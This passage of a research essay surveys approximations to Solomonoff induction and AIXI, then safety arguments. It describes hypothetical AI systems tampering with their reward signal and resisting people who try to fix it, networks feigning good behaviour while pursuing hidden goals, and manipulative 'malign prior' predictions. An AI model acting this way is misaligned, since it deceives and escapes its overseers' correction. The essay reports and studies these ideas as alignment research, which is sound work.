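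This is a reasonable account of how a local learner could become an inventive one. It also makes the comparison with Solomonoff induction less informative, because what the system discovers depends on its learned habits of search, and we can no longer tell from a function's size in parameter space whether the system will find it. Kaarel considers tools, language, logic and deliberate thinking about how to think more central to intelligence than anything like gradient descent. Bushnaq sees them as useful heuristics on top of a basic ability to generalise, and neither proposes an experiment to settle their disagreement.

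### Telling approximation from a general preference for simplicity

Sterkenburg showed that every computable predictor favours simplicity in some sense and approximates Solomonoff induction on some machine. A fair test of whether deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction therefore has to fix the machine in advance and look for more than a preference for simplicity.

The first is how steeply probability falls with complexity. If it fell like 2^(-K/2), complex functions would still have most of the total probability, because there are 2^K functions of complexity K. Using Lempel–Ziv complexity, probability falls steeply enough to prevent this in Mingard and colleagues' strongly biased network, but not in their weakly biased one, despite its factor of 10^25.

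A better test would use functions that have short, fast programs but look random to a compressor, such as the output of a simple cellular automaton. An approximate Solomonoff inductor should assign these much higher probability than random functions with the same Lempel–Ziv score, and should need fewer examples to learn them. A learner that only favors repetition would treat the two groups alike. The strings would have to be much longer than 128 bits for the choice of machine to matter less.

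If ordinary deep learning approximates Solomonoff induction, functions whose programs are about equally long and equally fast should take about the same number of examples to learn. Parity is a counterexample for networks trained from scratch with gradient descent.

Young and Witbrock also raise the possibility that transformers average over simpler machines with a fixed amount of memory. Such a mixture could learn to match brackets up to some depth but would fail on deeper nesting, whereas a mixture over all programs should find the general rule. They cite experiments by Delétang and others in which transformers generalised fairly well on tasks that need only fixed memory and worse on tasks that need more. These results fit the simpler mixture better, though Delétang and others suspected that gradient descent was the cause. If so, a network might be able to represent the general rule but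 never learn it.

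## Systems that look for short explanations of the data in front of them

A network with fixed parameters does most of its computation during training, before it is given a problem. Solomonoff induction has no training phase and searches for programs that explain the data it is given. Several recent systems also do their computation on the problem at hand, either by fitting a model to it or by using a language model to generate a possible explanation.

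### Fitting a network to one puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning at walls.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, start from the idea of finding the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, with anything at all in place of the missing answer. A short program will probably use the hidden rule to describe the examples, and it's then simplest to apply the same rule to the last grid. Searching all programs would take too long, so their system, CompressARC, considers only programs that work like this:

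1. Generate some random numbers from a seed stored in the program.
2. Pass them through a small neural network, which gives each possible colour a probability at each pixel.
3. Pick colours with those probabilities, using a second stored seed.

The right second seed makes the program print the known grids exactly. Its length roughly equals the network's log loss on those grids, so better predictions make it shorter. The first seed gets longer when the random numbers must carry more information about the puzzle. Finding the actual seeds would take exponential time, so CompressARC only estimates their lengths and uses gradient descent to minimise the total. The missing grid doesn't count towards the total, and the network's prediction for it is the answer.

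Liao and Gu examined the network as it solved a puzzle in which lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps the network was copying the lines, and after 350 it had most of the colours right. By the end, 14 of the 18 groups of random numbers carried no information. The other four contained the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, much as a person might write the rule down.

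CompressARC spent about 20 minutes on each puzzle and solved 20% of the public evaluation set, with two guesses per puzzle. An ordinary network trained only on the puzzle it had to solve scored 0.75%. But a brute-force search through hand-written rules had already solved 40% of a different set, and OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on internet text, scored 87.5% in 2024. CompressARC is interesting because it uses so little data.

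Liao and Gu also built a lot of knowledge into the network by hand, using the benchmark's training puzzles as a guide. The network treats rotated, reflected and colour-swapped versions of a puzzle alike, and it has special operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel.

The total that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which are fitted separately to each puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while even the largest grids (30 by 30 pixels, in ten colours) take about 3,000 bits to store directly. With the weights included, the program is far longer than the puzzle, so its length alone can't explain why CompressARC finds the right rule. The network's architecture must supply much of the preference for simple rules.

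### A population of networks

Solomonoff induction also averages over many explanations instead of picking one. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) cite this as the motivation for a method for training language models when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. Q Labs, where most of them work, tested it by training a model with 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens of web text. A single model soon stops improving when trained repeatedly on the same text, so q0 uses the extra passes to build a population of models.

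1. Train a model in cycles of two passes through the text. Each cycle begins with large updates, which push the model away from its last solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. Save a snapshot at the end of every cycle.
2. From the ninth cycle on, also train the model to match the predictions of its previous snapshot.
3. Do this for two models with different random starting points. After 64 cycles each, there are 128 snapshots.
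4. Give each snapshot a weight, and adjust the weights to minimise the log loss of the combined prediction on about 132,000 tokens kept out of training.

Mandal and colleagues measure data efficiency against nanochat, a set of reference models. An efficiency of 12.9 means the reference models would need 12.9 times as much text to reach the same loss.

| Method | Passes through the text | Validation loss | Data efficiency |
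|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models, averaged equally | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0 with five models and 480 snapshots | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

A plain ensemble already reaches a 10-fold gain, so most of the 12.9-fold gain comes from ordinary methods. q0 improves on the ensemble by a factor of 1.2 with the same number of passes, and by 1.3 with nearly four times as many. The saving in training is more impressive, because q0 matches the ensemble's loss after about 56 passes instead of 256.

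q0 takes the idea of exploring a large population from Solomonoff induction, but nothing in it measures description length. Every snapshot has the same number of parameters, and its weight depends only on how much it helps on the held-out text. Researchers have combined models in similar ways since at least the early 1990s. The second step also comes from earlier work on neural networks. When Mandal and colleagues removed it, the loss rose to 3.028, so it accounts for more than half of q0's advantage over the ensemble.

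q0 spreads its weight across several snapshots, whereas a Bayesian mixture would put nearly all its weight on the one with the lowest loss. When q0 is limited to eight snapshots, it picks only two of the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six are weaker but make different mistakes. This is closer to what the leading text compressors do than to Solomonoff induction.

A population can also waste computation. With only four training passes in total, four separate models trained for one pass each had a combined loss of 3.687, while one model trained for all four had a loss of 3.365. Using more snapshots also makes q0 slower after training, since each snapshot makes its own prediction.

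### Guessing programs instead of listing them

Both systems search only the possible settings of a network. A language model can write programs in any language, so in principle it can propose any computable hypothesis, and it doesn't have to go through them in order of length. Achille and Soatto show what this does to the cost of a search. They replace the weights 2^-length in Levin search with any distribution m over programs from which we can draw samples. If program A solves problem x in T steps, the search takes at most

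C · T / m(A|x) steps,

where m(A|x) is the probability of proposing A after reading the problem, and C is a factor for the cost of simulating A.

When m is 2^-length, finding a 100-bit program takes about 10^30 guesses, too many for any computer. But if a language model that has read the problem writes this program once in every thousand attempts, the search needs only about a thousand guesses. The program is still 100 bits long, but specifying it under the model's distribution takes only 10 bits. The other 90 bits come from the model's training and from clues in the problem.

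Random guessing without such knowledge doesn't reduce the expected running time. Suppose exactly one 40-bit string is correct. A program could guess the first 20 bits and then try all of the roughly one million ways to complete them. Each attempt takes about a million steps, but only about one in a million starts with the right guess, so the expected total is still about a trillion steps. Achille and Soatto therefore measure a solution by its running time divided by its probability, which is the same however we split the work between guessing and searching.

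They also show that if we run each guess to the end before trying another, the expected time can be infinite, even if we exclude programs that never stop, because some of the others run for so long. It is better to keep many attempts open and always continue the one with the lowest ratio of steps taken to probability. The total number of steps needed to find a solution is then at most about twice the lowest ratio at which any program finishes with a solution.

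As with Levin search, all of this requires a way to check the answer, which most prediction tasks don't provide.

### How good are the guesses?

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the shortest Python program that prints a given sequence. Some sequences were 128-byte pieces of text, human DNA or recorded speech. Others came from random programs in a small language with operations such as repeating, reversing and interleaving lists. The table shows how often a model's program printed the right sequence.

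| Model | Text | DNA | 8-bit audio | Random programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6.5% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 54.2% | 50.3% | 36.4% | 44.7% |
| SeqCoder-8B (trained for the test) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.5% |

Even the correct programs rarely compressed the data. GPT-4o's averaged 1.3 to 1.9 times the size of a gzip file of the same data, depending on the type of data. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs for the real data and found that over 95% simply contained the sequence.

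The real data may be an unfair test. Describing English or human speech takes more bytes than it would save on a 128-byte sequence, so there may be no program much shorter than the data. But the sequences generated by random programs do have short descriptions, and GPT-4o still failed on more than half of them.

SeqCoder learned to guess short programs, but mostly for sequences like those it was trained on. Yoran and colleagues trained it on a million pairs of programs and sequences from their random generator. On new sequences from the same generator, its correct programs took up only 56% as much space as gzip files, but it failed on nearly all the real data.

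Writing compact code may be less of an obstacle than finding the pattern. In *CodeGolf Bench*, Padwal (2026) told models what to print and asked for the shortest code that would print it. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat about 71% of human solutions on average, though this counts only its best attempt at each problem. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier.

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tested twelve language models, including a much newer one that he calls GPT5Sol, on continuing sequences. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A program for a bare Turing machine would have to include a map to produce this sequence. A language model already has the geographical knowledge, so the rule takes only a few words.

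Hernández-Orallo measures the difficulty of a sequence in bits. The difficulty is the length of the rule, when encoded using a small language model that has seen the start of the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens needed to carry out the rule. This is essentially the logarithm of the search effort in Achille and Soatto's formula. He also requires that no other rule of similar length gives a different continuation. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this requirement. The next letter is c if each letter appears as many times as its position in the alphabet, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

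The models did worse as the number of bits rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Across a reported window of about 190 bits, the method can produce and verify problems that GPT5Sol, the strongest of the models tested, can't solve. So better models haven't eliminated the computation that search requires. But the number of bits depends on the small model used to measure it, and a stronger model may assign the same rule a much higher probability.

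*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* tests whether 26 open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, implicitly average over programs when they predict without writing code. The models predicted streams of digits from a known class of simple programs, and the researchers compared their log loss with that of the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which only counts symbols. A mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.1 can never have a log loss more than log2(10), or 3.3 bits, higher than the estimator's. After 24 digits, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the estimator's, and the median model's was 36.5 bits higher.

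This is good evidence that most of these models don't behave like a mixture that gives symbol counting a substantial weight. It is weaker evidence about the best ones, because three of them settled at 7 to 13 bits behind over 256 digits, as would a mixture that gave symbol counting a smaller weight. The test also doesn't cover systems that write programs and run them. The paper considers such systems more promising for this kind of induction, and argues that proposing candidate programs now takes few resources and that checking them is the bottleneck.

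### Hypotheses the model never suggests

Once a language model has proposed several explanations, we can weight them and average their predictions. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this on Mini-ARC, a version of the ARC puzzles with grids of 5 by 5 cells. GPT-4 proposed rules in English, and each rule got a weight proportional to

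simplicity × accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of cells in the example grids that the rule gets right. Simplicity falls linearly from 1 for the shortest description to about 0 for the longest.

This simplicity score is very different from 2^-length. Three rules of 20, 30 and 40 tokens score 1, 0.5 and 0, but the same three rules score 1, 0.95 and 0.9 if a useless rule of 220 tokens is added. Solomonoff induction also discards any program that gets the data wrong, whereas here a rule that gets a tenth of the cells wrong keeps 90% of its weight.

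Barber and colleagues compared their method with Bayesian model averaging, which gave all the rules equal prior weight and penalised each wrong cell much more heavily than their method did.

| Case | Solomonoff-inspired weights | Bayesian model averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting columns, 6 proposed rules | 64% of cells correct | 48% |
| Moving an object to the centre, 6 proposed rules | 100% | 100% |
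| Shifting columns, 20 proposed rules | 60% | 64% |

On a 25-cell grid, these differences are four cells in one direction and one in the other. Barber and colleagues conclude that their method is better calibrated, meaning its confidence better matches how often it is right, but three cases are too few to establish that. In the second case, the new method simply gave correct answers a lower probability, about 80% compared with at least 96% for Bayesian averaging.

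In the shifting-column puzzles, the proposed rules are a bigger problem than the choice of weights. The true rule moves odd columns one way and even columns the other, but none of the listed proposals distinguishes odd columns from even ones. Most are variations on copying objects up or down. Asking for 20 rules instead of 6 produced more variations and didn't clearly improve accuracy. Bayesian averaging still gave some cells a probability near 90%, because the weights of the proposed rules must add up to one, which leaves no weight for a rule that GPT-4 didn't propose.

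Solomonoff induction avoids this because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight from the start. A mixture over proposed rules has a log-loss guarantee only for the rules it contains. Language models usually give every program some probability, but if the right program has a probability of one in a trillion, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it.

One remedy is to spend half the search time on programs the model suggests and the other half on Levin search. This at most doubles the time needed to find any program the model would have suggested, and it eventually reaches every program. But even a supercomputer would need decades to find an 80-bit program by Levin search, so finding longer programs still depends on the model's suggestions.

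## Safety results from the ideal models, and whether they carry over

The universal prior used in Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign", because some of the programs with the most weight could contain intelligent beings who would manipulate anyone relying on its predictions. Other researchers have used AIXI to study agents that tamper with their own rewards and agents that defer to a human mentor on anything new. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, so these results matter in practice only if they also hold for approximations.

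### The malign prior argument

Mark Xu laid out the argument in detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what a camera will record and base an important decision on the predictions.

1. **Short programs can contain reasoners.** The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Xu guesses that in a favourable language its rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and a rule for reading output from the grid takes 2. He allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe of this kind. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution needs.
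2. **Some of the reasoners would want influence.** They could discover that a short program generates their universe, and that their actions therefore affect the universal prior. If people elsewhere make decisions with that prior, changing its predictions is a way to get what they want in other universes.
3. **They could control the output.** They could work out the simplest ways to read bits from their universe, such as checking one cell at regular intervals, and then set those cells as they liked.
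4. **They would predict well until it mattered.** They could reproduce the camera's data for years while less accurate programs dropped out. At the important decision, they would switch to whatever prediction served their purposes.

For this to work, their program has to compete with an honest one, which simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. The honest program needs extra bits to locate one particular camera in the universe. The reasoners save some of these bits because they only care about data that someone will use for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given group of reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other cases would save them 30 to 40 bits, which would increase their program's weight by a factor of at least a billion.

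These numbers are little more than guesses. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) reduces the comparison to whether the reasoners' laws of physics take more bits to describe than the location of our planet and its predictor. He doesn't know which takes more, but he thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule out such an intervention either, because it allows about 1,000 mistakes if the honest program is 1,000 bits long, and the reasoners might need only one. Wyeth points out that moments simple enough to single out become rarer over time, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene. But this could take many years, and the risk would be highest around the most important decisions.

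### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The switch doesn't have to be written into the program, because it results from the reasoners' own plans, just as a short description of physics can produce liars without mentioning lying.

The reasoners also can't observe which parts of their universe the program prints. Even if they guessed the right cell, they couldn't tell whether turning it on would print a 1 or a 0. Xu suggests they could use many possible channels at once. He also reports Christiano's reply that the honest program has to read its data from an awkward place too, so only the difference between the two matters.

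The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The reasoners live inside a computable program, so they can't simulate anyone who uses the uncomputable prior. They can study people who use approximations, but a practical approximation will favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. So the reasoners can influence the true universal prior, but they don't know what effect they want to have on it, and they can't influence the fast approximations they are able to understand.

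One commenter replied that people often manipulate processes they can't simulate. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the officials will trust without building a copy of the government. The reply is fair, but it requires the reasoners to predict much more efficiently than the procedure running them. Nostalgebraist accepts that this may be possible but complains that presentations of the argument don't address it.

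Wyeth lists further requirements. The reasoners must evolve fairly early, have a lot of computing power, care about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want different things. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the malignity argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that advises humanity on whether to fight a war. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators will make the advice they prefer appear to succeed, so it recommends what they want. Matolcsi mostly attributes the problem to asking the oracle only for probabilities. He argues that people should also weigh each possibility by how much depends on it, since the decision matters far more if the world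 is real. He too thinks that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term.

### Would a speed prior help?

Penalising running time should hurt a program that has to simulate a civilisation evolving, learning physics and studying other universes before it can predict anything. Xu thinks this might let other programs dominate. But even 10^30 steps add a penalty of only about 100 bits, and the honest program gets a similar penalty because it also has to simulate a universe. A speed prior would shift weight from both programs to faster approximations, and we would then need to know whether those are safe.

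Xu describes an argument by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs might not be safe. Finding a very fast model can take longer than finding a slower one that is good enough, so a program that is fast overall may run a slower model inside it. This would leave that model time to pursue other aims.

Similar arguments apply to a trained network that behaves well only because it expects this to serve some other goal. Such a network has to work out both what its trainers want and how to pursue its own goal. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that a strong penalty on computation would eliminate this extra reasoning. It also gives the rebuttal that, with large enough models and varied enough tasks, both speed and simplicity favour networks that do their own learning, and these networks could have their own goals.

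*Musings on the Speed Prior* allows that some speed prior might prevent this kind of deception, but doubts that one would solve the related problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows, rather than only what they would believe anyway. A speed penalty could favour honest answers, but only in combination with a preference for simplicity. Even that isn't a full solution if honest answers can require an arbitrarily more complicated model.

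A reviewer of Xu's post argues that any powerful AI could be vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason about who might be simulating it. On this view, both speed priors and neural networks could be vulnerable.

The approximations built so far are too limited for the original argument to apply, because neither a context tree nor a small BrainPhoque program can simulate a civilisation. But the point about timing carries over, since Li and Teng's rare-prefix predictor could fail at the worst possible moment even without a reasoner inside it.

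### Agents that interfere with their rewards

AIXI maximises the reward it receives, which may differ from what its designers meant the reward to represent. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) examined this difference in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*.

They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1, which accurately reports how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

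- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number the camera sees.

Both explanations fit all the data as long as nothing blocks the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If the reward goes up to 1, the second explanation is right, and the agent can get the maximum reward without improving the world. It then has a reason to stop people from removing the paper. It can always use more resources to make the paper slightly more secure, so it would compete with people for those resources.

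This is an informal argument that depends on several assumptions:

- The agent plans for long-term reward and can think of hypotheses at least as well as a person can.
- It understands the value of experiments and runs them when they are worth the cost.
- It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the first explanation.
- The experiment is cheap.
- The agent has enough possible actions to make interference feasible.
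- It can outcompete people who try to stop it.

None of these conditions requires Solomonoff induction, so the argument applies to any approximation that meets them. Judging the state of the world more accurately doesn't help, because the box is already perfectly accurate. But the argument only applies to systems that try to maximise their reward, and training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce such a system.

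### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter had already proposed a more cautious agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent learns from its history as AIXI does, but chooses actions differently.

1. Rank the world-models by their current weight, and keep the heaviest ones until their combined weight passes a threshold β.
2. For each plan, find the kept model in which it earns the least.
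3. Choose the plan with the best worst case.
4. Compare this worst case with an estimate of what a mentor, such as a human expert, would earn. If the mentor looks better, let the mentor act.

Suppose four models have weights of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, and β is 95%, so the agent keeps the first three. Plan A earns 0.9 in every model except the third, where it earns nothing. Plan B always earns 0.5. Averaging over all four models favours A, with an expected reward of about 0.85. The pessimistic agent prefers B, because A's worst case is zero. If it expects the mentor to earn 0.6, it asks the mentor to act instead. Lowering β to 85% would remove the third model, and the agent would choose A.

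Cohen and Hutter proved two main results. First, for any chosen type of event that has never happened, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely to be the first to cause it, even if the designers don't identify the event to the agent. Second, the agent's performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero.

The first result holds because the set of models is so large. For each realistic model, the set contains a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the twin never loses weight relative to the original. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin and expects very little reward from any plan that causes the event.

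This requires a β very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 2^-1,000 and its twin takes 20 more bits to describe. Under Bayesian updating, the true model's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. To be 99% sure of always keeping the twin, we would need to set β within about 2^-1,027 of 1. The agent would then take an enormous number of possible disasters seriously. It would also avoid simple new events that are harmless or good, unless the mentor caused them first.

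The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's models, as Solomonoff's convergence theorem does. A practical version would also need:

- separate models of the world, with reliable weights for the unlikely ones
- a way to find the worst case for each plan
- a mentor whose own actions are safe enough to copy

A neural network trained to predict usually gives only one averaged prediction. The pessimistic agent also depends on models of rare environments, where Li and Teng's guarantees are weakest. An engineer could train several networks and treat their disagreement as a warning. This might make an agent more careful in unfamiliar situations, but the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

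### Do trained agents become more like AIXI?

AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that announced its launch in 2026, thinks these results will become more relevant as AI improves. It believes that agents that are trained with rewards and keep learning over long periods approach some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It acknowledges that this claim needs to be more rigorous, and that it doesn't know how closely or by what route such agents would approach AIXI. Two of its open questions are how limits on computation change the preference for simplicity, and how agents should reason about themselves as they improve. Wyeth, who works there, takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance" that AIXI is just the simplest model that captures the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

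AIXI Labs plans to develop safer variants of AIXI, starting from Cohen's work on conservative agents, and then adapt the best methods to agents built from language models. It wants these agents to be closer to ideally corrigible, meaning they let people correct them. It also plans to look for ways its safety methods could fail. One idea, which it calls MC-AIXI-LLM, resembles the Monte Carlo agent described earlier, except that a language model would suggest possible actions and write programs that define rewards. AIXI Labs says it won't advocate training language models to be more like AIXI.

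In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth discusses what engineers would need to apply these results to real systems. A pretrained language model gives explicit probabilities, so it can serve as AIXI's predictor. Training it with rewards turns it into a system that acts without showing its plans, and Wyeth concedes that people may have less access to a model's internals than the AIXI framework assumes. He suggests making agents short-sighted by training them only on short-term feedback, and making them pessimistic by detecting unfamiliar inputs, perhaps with a mixture of expert networks. These are research directions and don't yet come with guarantees.

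A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement accepts that we can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to think that popular training methods produce one. AIXI's task is to maximise reward, whereas developers use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. They pretrain a model on human data and then train it in episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter thinks they will keep doing this because it makes behaviour easier to judge and generalisation easier to predict.

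The commenter would rather model the problem as an assistance game, in which an agent has to work out what a person wants and help them get it. The commenter would find it more convincing to see a series of agents that get better at assistance until one suddenly starts ignoring the person's signals, as AIXI would.

Another objection, associated with the alignment researcher Alex Turner, is that "reward is not the optimization target". Training uses rewards to change a network's parameters, which makes some behaviour more likely. The resulting network might pursue reward, or it might pursue something else that was correlated with reward in training. A commenter on Wyeth's post similarly objects that AIXI is "blind to inner alignment", because its definition already includes the goal, so it can't be used to predict which goal training will produce.

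Wyeth responds that developers want systems that work on longer tasks and learn as they go. Such a system would receive many updates during a task, and developers might also show it its rewards directly. Its situation would then be much more like AIXI's, though he accepts that it might still not care about reward. He considers three ways this could happen:

- Rewards stop affecting the system after deployment, and it starts behaving in some unexpected way.
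- It becomes much more intelligent, thinks about itself differently and stops caring about reward.
- It always wanted something else, which matched reward until circumstances changed.

Wyeth has become less worried about the second and especially the third. A capable system will have earned rewards across a huge range of tasks and through several major changes in its training. He asks why its abilities wouldn't also break down if its goal could suddenly change with the date. He suspects, but isn't sure, that a system that generalises well enough to become superintelligent may also generalise to pursuing reward.

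He also thinks AIXI can represent something similar to learning the wrong goal. AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, so a malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could give it a lasting and badly mistaken belief about what earns reward. But he grants that the AIXI framework leads him to think less about alignment and more about control.

His argument from generalisation works better against strange goals than against ordinary ones. A goal that changes on a certain date is needlessly complicated, but "complete the task" and "get a high reward" are both simple, and training can't distinguish them as long as they lead to the same behaviour. The ambiguity resembles the one between the box and the camera, which AIXI would settle with an experiment because it wants the reward under either explanation. A system that already cares about completing tasks has no such motive. Wyeth regards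 both kinds of system as dangerous by default, but a safety method that controls what an agent expects to be rewarded for would only work on an agent that wants reward.

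## Whether alignment effort is better spent here or on tractable problems

Alignment researchers who study universal induction could instead work on problems where they can measure progress with existing AI systems. The main reason to study it anyway is to develop the theory of ideal predictors and agents, which is a much weaker reason to build better approximations.

### Starting with unlimited computing power

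The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, used to choose research problems by asking which parts of alignment it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Nate Soares defended this method in a 2015 post for MIRI.

Soares argues that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody would know how to program it to make as much diamond as possible. We do know how to get high scores from an indestructible box that asks questions and grades the answers. A limited version of AIXI could test every program up to some length as a model of the box, then use the programs that pass to choose answers with high predicted scores. But this method uses only the programs' outputs. It has no way to count the carbon atoms represented inside a program, so it can't tell which future contains the most diamond.

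Soares thinks that if we can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, we are probably missing a concept that a practical solution would need. He uses chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves don't. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching a tree of all possible moves. The full tree is far too big to search, and it took more than four decades to build a computer that beat the world champion, but practical chess programs still needed the idea of a search tree.

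Soares's argument supports research on ideal agents, but not research on approximating Solomonoff induction. He separates problems we can solve in principle but not in practice from problems we can't solve even in principle. He says that solving the first kind tends to make AI more capable and is a lower priority for alignment. Sequence prediction is a problem of the first kind, since Solomonoff induction already solves it in principle. Soares also suspects that an ideal method for building models we can inspect would be easier to scale down than Solomonoff induction, but nobody had found such a method when he wrote.

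MIRI's research agenda also treats Solomonoff induction as a first step. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say it specifies which worlds are possible, how likely each one is and how to score a predictor. But Solomonoff induction assumes the predictor is outside the world it predicts. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world, where other things can damage it or switch it off. Soares and Fallenstein left open which programs count as possible worlds for such an agent, and what a simplicity prior over those worlds would look like.

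They looked for problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specifically useful for alignment and unsafe to delegate to AI. They admit that progress on their agenda might make intelligent systems in general easier to design, but they argue that it would help alignment more. Without a formal account of the problem that a system's heuristics are supposed to solve, they say, people would have to rely on intuition to judge whether the system is safe.

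### Theories of learning agents

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but wants a theory that covers agents with limited computing power. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims for designs that are provably aligned under explicit assumptions. Engineers would still have to check that the real system meets them. Kosoy thinks this is much better than relying on a series of informal steps, any of which could hide a mistake. She also argues that without a theory, we can't be confident that experimental results will extend to larger systems or new situations.

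Kosoy thinks every fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. If we don't understand some aspect of agency, an AI system that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI systems, and a system that has it is probably unaligned, because we don't know how an important part of it works. This argument doesn't help us decide which questions to answer first, and it assumes that partial understanding is nearly worthless. But doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is more convincing for a system that could outwit the people testing it.

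Kosoy and AIXI Labs both emphasise traps, which are actions an agent can never undo. For example, suppose one button gives an agent a reward of 1 forever, another gives it −1 forever, and nothing shows which is which. The agent can only find out by pressing one, and then it's too late to switch. Textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume agents can recover from their mistakes. AIXI Labs argues that these theories therefore can't address the central problem of alignment, which is how to teach an agent to act for us without letting it corrupt the teaching. Solving that problem requires an agent to avoid traps it has never experienced.

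Some environments are hard to learn even without traps. Kosoy describes an agent that earns a reward only by entering the right password, and can try as often as it likes. With a 30-bit password, the environment takes little more than 30 bits to describe, and the right password takes only a few dozen keystrokes to enter. But the agent may need about a billion attempts to find it. A theory of efficient learning therefore needs a narrower class of environments that is still rich enough to describe the real world. Kosoy calls a prior over such a class a frugal universal prior, and she thinks deep learning may already be using one.

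AIXI Labs prefers AIXI because it thinks the alignment problem can be stated only in a model of highly general agents. It would study efficient, provably correct algorithms if any existed for such general environments, but it considers requiring efficiency and provable correctness too restrictive. It also thinks that building a theory of safety directly on efficient algorithms would basically mean replacing deep learning.

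AIXI Labs' top priority is to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence is dangerous. It wants a theory that explains modern machine learning, covers the risk of losing control and makes surprising predictions that experiments confirm. If alignment is very hard, AIXI Labs expects ordinary science to eventually produce a solid case for pausing AI development, and it hopes to produce one sooner. It says it will also publish any results that point the other way.

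AIXI Labs also argues that this research is neglected, because academics have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and universal priors. The field is small, but Ebtekar and colleagues, Li and Teng, and Goldberg and colleagues all published in it in 2026. AIXI Labs has a grant from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI lists learning theory as a research area, though its questions in that area are about real training, such as which optimisers and architectures make helpful behaviour more likely. Neglect is an ambiguous sign of whether the research is worth doing, since academics may have left because they thought there was little more to find.

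### Reasons to work on something else

Some readers of Soares's post thought that assuming unlimited computing power would lead researchers to the wrong problems. AIXI can use one complete model of the world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to an AI's goal of making diamond if its model no longer contains atoms. One commenter argued that a system with limited resources would never have a single true model. It would switch between several rough ones, and the problem would be to keep the concept of diamond consistent across them. The commenter thought experimental machine learning was better suited to this problem, and that developers would have to solve it anyway to build a general AI.

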